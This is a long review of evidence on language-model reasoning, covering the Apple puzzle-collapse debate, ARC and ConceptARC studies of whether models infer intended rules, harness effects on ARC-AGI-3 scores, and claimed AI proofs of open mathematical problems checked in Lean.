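Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds' accuracy fell to almost zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the sizes they could not solve, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for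 planning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply published on 10 June, Alex Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiments had mostly measured other things. He credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Apple team answered several of his objections in a revised version.

Lawsen's first objection was about output limits. A Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, while the models could output at most 64,000. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that this was well below the limit and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.

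Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list. Their evidence is stronger on this point, at least for puzzles of up to ten disks.

Lawsen was clearly right about River Crossing. Some of the puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, had no solution, yet the models received zero on them. The Apple team removed these cases but answered that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward anyway, and the three-pair puzzle needs only 11 crossings.

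Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves themselves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This suggests that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they worked it out, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues noted.

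His last main objection was that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a short puzzle with many choices may require a search. The Apple results support this, since models could make around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by the fourth crossing in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare in training data, and said they only compared different sizes of the same puzzle.

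Critics suggested that supplying the algorithm made no difference in Tower of Hanoi because the models already knew it. The Apple team pointed to the same result in Checker Jumping, which they thought was less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends. A model following it would still have to search, so the test involved more than carrying out known steps.

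### How small errors add up

A constant error rate could explain much of the Tower of Hanoi result, because even a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long plan. If a model gets each move right with probability p and can't correct mistakes, it gets all n moves right with probability p^n. The table shows this probability for two values of p.

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99% accuracy per move |
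|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | Below 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Practically zero |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A gradual decline over the number of moves therefore looks like a sudden collapse when results are plotted by number of disks.

DeepSeek-R1's results fit compounding error well. It solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3 percent accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve only 3 percent of nine-disk puzzles, or fewer than one in 25, and the Apple team found that it collapsed at nine disks. Compounding error would also produce the early mistakes that counted against Lawsen's output-limit explanation. A model with 99 percent accuracy per move makes its first mistake around move 100 on average,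 however many moves the full solution needs.

The Apple team also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most likely next token. It still collapsed, with one fewer disk than before. This suggests that random token choice was not the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without randomness, so compounding errors could still explain the collapse.

Some results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If every move is equally hard, the number of disks should not affect when the first mistake happens. Compounding error also doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. It explains River Crossing poorly too, because a model that failed only through slips would need to get about a third of its moves wrong to fail 99 percent of 11-move puzzles.

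### What a replication found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached so far. No single answer had to be long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. This is good evidence that output limits don't explain all the failures. Compounding error remains a possible cause, because a wrong move at any step could still ruin the attempt.

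They also had two copies of the model take turns, which made things worse. The pair began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

The River Crossing results were very different once the tests used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved even the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That solution is long but not hard to find. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their own agent. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs but a boat for three, which left far fewer safe moves.

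Gemini also had little trouble with puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the Apple team cited in their defence. That puzzle therefore showed a weakness in the models the team tested, not in reasoning models in general.

### Finding a plan and carrying it out

A model can fail because it doesn't find a plan, or because it makes a mistake while carrying one out. In Tower of Hanoi, supplying the algorithm didn't help, but asking for a program did. Both results suggest that the models had the right method but couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves. They would fail Linzen's standard of applying an algorithm reliably, but their failure on this puzzle is weak evidence that they can't work out a plan. The five-pair River Crossing puzzle is more a test of finding a plan.

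Monti and colleagues tested models on Sokoban puzzles in which finding the plan is trivial. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction, but the answer must have exactly the right number of moves. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b became much less accurate when the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

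Monti and colleagues interpret this as a limit on planning ahead, but their analysis suggests that the main problem was counting. The models often misjudged the length of the corridor, and on long corridors they sometimes repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. In another experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly because the model often described the corridor incorrectly, which is not a planning error.

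The corridor results are also evidence against a general tendency to give up on hard problems. The models wrote more as the corridors got longer, including when they failed, whereas the models the Apple team tested wrote less near their limits.

Other models do much better on the same puzzles. The May 2026 update of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the longest corridors, which have 90 to 100 squares. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 34 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 76 percent, compared with about 13 percent for GPT-5-mini in the original study. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78 percent. The 25-move limit therefore applies only to some models.

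La Malfa and colleagues also tested models on Mystery Blocksworld. Without tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 percent of the problems, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33 percent. GPT-5-mini marked each plan by judging whether it matched a reference answer, which is less reliable than using a validator. When it marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score varied by up to six points, far too little to explain the gap between the two models. But across the four PlanBench domains in the study, GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent and GPT-5.4 only 28. The older, smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at planning, so the test settings may have lowered GPT-5.4's score. The Gemini result is easier to interpret, and it shows that at least one recent model can solve nearly all of these small problems even when they are disguised.

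Logic puzzles give a better idea of how well models find solutions, because the answer is usually a completed grid and takes little space to write. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 types of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty and checked the solutions with software. GPT-5 solved 83.8 percent of puzzles at the "trivial" level, 69.5 at "human easy", 58.1 at "human normal" and only 5.7 at "human hard". Three open models solved at most 1 percent of the hard puzzles, although one, Kimi K2, wrote an average of about 61,000 tokens on each. The length of the required answer can't easily explain these failures, but slips during a long deduction could still contribute. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

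## Unfamiliar puzzles and games

Planning tests such as Blocksworld include the rules, and a model could do well on them by storing one method per domain. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to make this approach much harder. Each task has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples.

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets one more grid and has to produce its transformed version, with every cell correct. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The first grid of each pair has several coloured shapes at different heights, and the second is the same except that the top and bottom shapes are missing. A person would probably infer the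 rule "remove the top and bottom shapes" and could apply it to shapes of any number, colour or size.

Chollet wanted the tasks to need as little learned knowledge as possible. They involve ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which he considers close to innate in people. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, reports the best scores only on task sets it hasn't published, to reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). This protection isn't perfect, because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's computers. Developers can also train a model on thousands of similar tasks, which would make the format familiar without revealing the hidden rules.

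A typical person doesn't solve all the ARC-AGI tasks, though ARC Prize describes them as easy for people. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two of them solved it, which shows that the tasks are solvable. On the published evaluation tasks of the first version, people averaged 64 percent.

### From grids to games

Models have improved quickly on the grid tasks. The best program in the 2024 competition solved about 54 percent of the first version's hidden tasks, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 then reached 88 percent on a different hidden set. ARC Prize made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best score rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to above 90 percent by July 2026.

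ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what each action does, how the guards behave and what ends the level. The player therefore has to decide what evidence to collect, whereas a grid task provides it all at the start.

The score depends on both the share of games the player solves and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the logs of these tests that the average person would score 48 percent on the public games.

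*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark launched, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.50 percent. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 30.16 percent.

### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model during a test. In these games, the harness largely determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

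ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It lets the model carry notes forward, but the model has to choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it also keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long, which OpenAI calls compaction. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning effort setting.

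| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. The lowest setting should produce little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain there probably came from a better record of the game so far.

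An earlier experiment helps explain the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

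Researchers can switch the memory limit on and off. The Provider Adapter is a set of memory features that, according to ARC Prize, adds no knowledge of the games. If Astra can infer the rules of nearly every game when it remembers its earlier thinking, its lower score is poor evidence that it can't infer them. The people in ARC Prize's tests kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in that respect.

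The lower score still reflects some of the model's ability, because choosing what to write down requires some judgment about which facts will matter later. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. The Standard harness is also fairer for comparing developers. The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

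How Astra played is more informative than its score alone. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. A player that found solutions by trying everything would need far more actions. Astra's notes also contain short plans. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms, which the model identified by their colour numbers. In the Standard harness, the model chooses to carry such notes forward, so they probably affect its later moves.

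Retrieving stored solutions is unlikely to explain these results alone, because the games were hidden and the model had to discover the rules. A more plausible explanation is that the model knows many common game mechanics and can recognise and combine them in a new game, as human players do. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

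Other harnesses let the model write and run programs. In one of these, Astra built a maze solver, then added programs for combat and predicting the patrols. The search for a plan may then happen in the program instead of the model, so ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for running AI agents, reports 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. This is a claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's verified scores.

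EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two figures in late October. Newer models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) ranked in late November, so the Standard score may no longer be the highest.

### The Santa Fe study of stated rules

Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the answer, to test Mitchell's worry that models may be right for the wrong reasons.

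They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler tasks in the ARC format. Its 480 tasks cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten rules for each concept and three test grids for each rule. The models were o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from the first half of 2025. The team compared their answers with those of people recruited online for an earlier study.

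The models received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, while people saw pictures. Without tools, o3 got 77.1 percent of the grids right, compared with 73.0 percent for people, 66.0 for Gemini and 60.2 for Claude. Some of Claude's errors were only in formatting, and its score rises to 72.5 percent if those answers count as correct.

The team then sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule captures the idea the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. The team classified the rules that all three models gave when the models could also run Python programs, and the rules that o3 gave without tools. The last four columns of the table divide up only the correct answers.

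| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no tools | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3, with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

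o3 matched people on accuracy, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those rules out raises it to 9 percent. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, it would be 26 percent, close to o3's.

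Classifying the rules took some judgment, but four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules and agreed on about 85 percent of them. The rule a model stated matched the grid it produced in more than 90 percent of cases, including many where the grid was wrong. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers, though a model could also have found the answer first and then stated a rule that described it.

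### A rule that sorts shapes by colour code

In the task with the top and bottom shapes, Gemini gave an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The rule was to sort the shapes by size, smallest first, break ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and remove the first two. The digits are arbitrary labels, but breaking ties with them happened to give the right answer in the examples.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Let blue be 1, red 2, green 3 and yellow 4. An example grid has these shapes from top to bottom:

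- blue, 3 cells
- yellow, 3 cells
- green, 5 cells
- red, 3 cells

The intended rule removes blue and red because they are at the top and bottom. Gemini's rule puts the three small shapes first, in the order blue, red, yellow, and also removes blue and red. Suppose the test grid has the same shapes with blue and yellow swapped. The intended rule would remove yellow and red, while Gemini's would still remove blue and red. In the actual task, Gemini's output grid was wrong.

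On other tasks, such a rule gave the right answer. In one, the goal was to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent colours and return the one with the second-smallest digit, which happened to be the middle one. The team also describes a task with only two plausible outputs, where even an irrelevant rule would be right about half the time.

### When the models saw pictures

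When the models received images, as people had, their accuracy fell sharply. Without tools, o3 got 5.6 percent of the grids right, Claude 5.2 percent and Gemini 4.2 percent. Python raised o3's accuracy to 29.2 percent by letting it use image-processing software, but made little difference to the other two.

On many of the tasks shown as images, the models stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. With Python, Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5 percent of tasks but got only 5.8 percent of the grids right, and Claude stated it on 14.4 percent but got 6.9 percent right. o3 stated it on 40.0 percent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place. In these cases accuracy understates how well the models inferred rules, whereas with text it overstated it. Visual errors don't explain the whole difference between images and text, though, because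 o3 also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text, where it did so on about 57 percent of tasks.

### Ten test inputs for each rule

Another way to find out whether a solver has a general rule is to test that rule many times. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote software that generates new tasks for the 16 concepts. The resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 tasks, each with three examples and ten test inputs. The researchers tested only models with publicly downloadable weights, so that others could repeat the work.

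The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93.2 percent of the tasks but all ten in only 23.2 percent, so in about 70 percent of tasks it got some inputs right and others wrong. This would not happen if it understood each task either completely or not at all.

A rule like Gemini's, which works only when the colours happen to be in a convenient order, would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary slips. A single wrong cell makes a grid wrong, and a solver that had the right rule but copied one grid in ten incorrectly would get all ten right only 35 percent of the time. People would make slips too. Sorting the models' stated rules, as the Santa Fe team did, would help separate the two explanations, but Mondorf and colleagues didn't do this.

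The researchers reviewed every task by hand to check that it was solvable. In 68.9 percent of tasks, at least one model solved each of the ten inputs. That is far more than the best model managed alone, so most of its failures weren't due to impossible tasks. Having only three examples may also have limited the models, because more wrong rules fit three examples by chance than fit a larger set. A small model trained from scratch solved all ten inputs in 2 percent of tasks after seeing three examples of each task, and in 58.3 percent after seeing 24.

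The models averaged 54 percent on the original ConceptARC tasks and 31 percent on the new ones. The original tasks have been public since 2023, so training on them may have raised the first score, but the new tasks may also be harder. Stronger closed models might do much better on the new tasks.

### Whether an unintended rule is a failure

Any set of examples fits many rules. People choose "remove the top and bottom shapes" partly because they see shapes and positions, and a model that receives rows of digits has no such reason to ignore their order. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. They describe the unintended rules as different from what the designers meant, not as incorrect. Block's warning about human chauvinism applies here too.

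Some of the unintended rules are arguably good. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. The Santa Fe team counted this as a substitute for the concept of containment, but computer programs commonly test whether something is enclosed in much the same way. A rule like this could work on many new grids. But renumbering the colours would change the answer given by the rule based on colour digits, even though the picture would look the same.

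Based on the study's percentages for the runs with Python, o3 stated an unintended rule on about 137 tasks and got the grid right on 76 of them, or 55 percent. Gemini got 54 percent right when it stated an unintended rule. When o3 stated the intended rule, it got 96 percent right. That figure is high partly by definition, since the intended rule gives the right answer unless the solver makes a slip. But the unintended rules had also fitted every example, and they still failed on nearly half of the test grids. Many of these models' unintended rules therefore failed to generalise, even by a standard that doesn't require the models to think like people.

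Beger and colleagues also tried to test the dependence on digits directly. They replaced the ten digits in the public ARC tasks with symbols such as "&" and "#", which leaves every puzzle unchanged, and gave GPT-5.2 the tasks in both forms. In two runs on the first version of ARC, it scored 77 and 81 percent with digits, and 63 and 67 percent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its accuracy fell from about 23 percent with digits to 17 and 13 percent with symbols. The researchers think training on ARC tasks had made the model depend on the usual digits. The symbols may also have been harder for it to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because the text would still consist of digits but any rule based on their order would break. GPT-5.2 kept most of its accuracy on the first version, so much of its performance there can't have depended on the digits.

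An interactive game gives a player more chances to discover that a rule is accidental. If Gemini had been able to test its rule on a new grid, it would have learnt that the colour order didn't matter. Astra gets this kind of feedback after every action in ARC-AGI-3, so its results are less likely to depend on an accidental rule than a single correct grid is. Researchers could check this by classifying the rules in Astra's notes, as the Santa Fe team did, and by changing the colours halfway through a game.

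## Solutions to open mathematical problems

Nobody knows the answer to an open mathematical problem, whereas the designers of ARC Prize's hidden games know how to win them. A model that solves an open problem therefore can't have copied a complete solution from its training data, although it may have copied the method. A proof also has to justify its conclusion step by step, so Mitchell's worry that models may reach right answers for the wrong reasons applies less to proofs than to grid puzzles.

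Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, or a program can check it if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms or from results already proved. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four requirements: the formal statement must express the actual problem, the code must compile, the theorem it proves must be exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. Programs can check all but the first, which people must judge.

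### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, most points have 12 others at distance 1. Four of these are five steps away along a row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6n pairs. With more points and a better choice of spacing, the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

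OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs an arrangement with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that 0.014 works.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce more pairs at distance 1. It used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they had consequences for points in a plane.

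A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. On 26 June, according to a post on skybrian-links, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean version that he had steered ChatGPT to write. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the original proof is 18 pages long and the Lean version has 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length comes from a deep theorem that the written proof could cite but that nobody had yet put into Lean.

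Much less is public about how the model found the proof. According to Quanta Magazine, two experts used another OpenAI model to rewrite the published summary of its reasoning. OpenAI had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but the announcement describes only this success. Outsiders can therefore be confident in the theorem without knowing how many failed attempts came before it.

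### Existing solutions mistaken for new ones

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But the model had found solutions in existing papers. A website run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had listed the problems as open, which meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

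Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is retrieval in the ordinary sense. The episode also shows that researchers have to check whether a problem is really open. They can be fairly sure that the unit distance problem was, because so many specialists had worked on it that a published solution is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A published solution to an obscure problem is easier to miss. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved, and that the solutions were often straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

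In a lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao treats contamination as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution it has seen. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research.

### Models paired with search or a proof checker

Google DeepMind and Tao used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In AlphaEvolve, language models write and revise programs that construct possible answers, and a separate program scores the results so that the best can be developed further. Because the scoring happens outside the language models, a success is evidence about the whole system. It is compatible with Kambhampati's 2024 position, which allowed for combining language models with external checks.

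Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent that searches for Lean proofs on all 353 Erdős statements in a public collection, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these nine statements came from seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously solved. The answer to a fifth depended on which of three meanings of "density" Erdős had intended, and the problem is still open under one of them. For the other two, the agent had settled only some parts or a variant. All nine proofs were valid, but a valid proof of a Lean statement doesn't always answer the question mathematicians cared about.

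### Counting the failures

Suppose one company's model solves all ten open problems it tries, while another's solves ten out of 1,000. If the companies announce only their successes, their results look the same. Tao has complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that outsiders often don't know the cost or how much people guided the model. After OpenAI announced results on ten problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that the company hasn't disclosed how many.

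A valid proof remains valid even if the model fails on other problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the successes an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. But the problems a model solves are probably the ones that suit its methods, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how it would do on the next problem.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore asked Bloom to choose the problems in advance. He picked 68 open conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult, with the requirement that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Because Lean checks the proofs, the test needs no answer key, which could contain errors. Epoch has had to correct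 many of its older FrontierMath problems.

In the results published in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Including the benchmark run, it solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
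|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 other problems, 172 in all, and solved none of them. Its chance of success evidently varied from problem to problem, since it solved two problems on every attempt but never solved most of the rest. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run.

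These scores may understate the model's mathematical ability, because it had to write each proof in Lean as well as find it. An argument like the 18-page unit distance proof could easily have used up the budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. So systems with more resources can do much more than the benchmark run suggests, but the 17 solutions don't give a success rate at any known cost.

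### The largest claims and who has checked them

That early October release consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). It is safer to call the results without Lean proofs candidate results than theorems until specialists have read them.

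The same model was behind the most prominent claim of the autumn. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours on a Lean version of the proof. OpenAI had started the work after hearing rumours that two mathematicians had solved a related problem, so people had some reason to think this one was within reach.

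In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct. But in October, Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the Lean check doesn't verify the written argument. The Clay Institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance before it considers a prize.

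OpenAI next claimed that its model had proved Yang–Mills theory mathematically sound, which is half of another Clay problem. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not fully understand, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

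Ten days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. The Lean community blog certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard library's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The verification is unusually strong, but the result is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. In a note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says that he chose the approach and steered the work, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps.

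Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own Navier–Stokes proof that day, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported in late November that nobody outside their team had yet checked it.

### New ideas or known ones

Arul Shankar, a number theorist, said the unit distance proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and gave "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory had more to contribute to such questions than they had suspected. The proof used old tools in a new way, but this use had some precedent, since Erdős's own grid already had a number-theoretic interpretation.

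The Yang–Mills proof relies more on an existing research programme, building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that with "ten Balabans" the problem would have been solved by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the unsolved half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved that half soon, that would be evidence that it can do more than complete other people's programmes.

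It is too early to judge how novel the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are, because few people understand them. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" without serious rewriting. Alpöge says he isn't yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann argument that Claude worked out.

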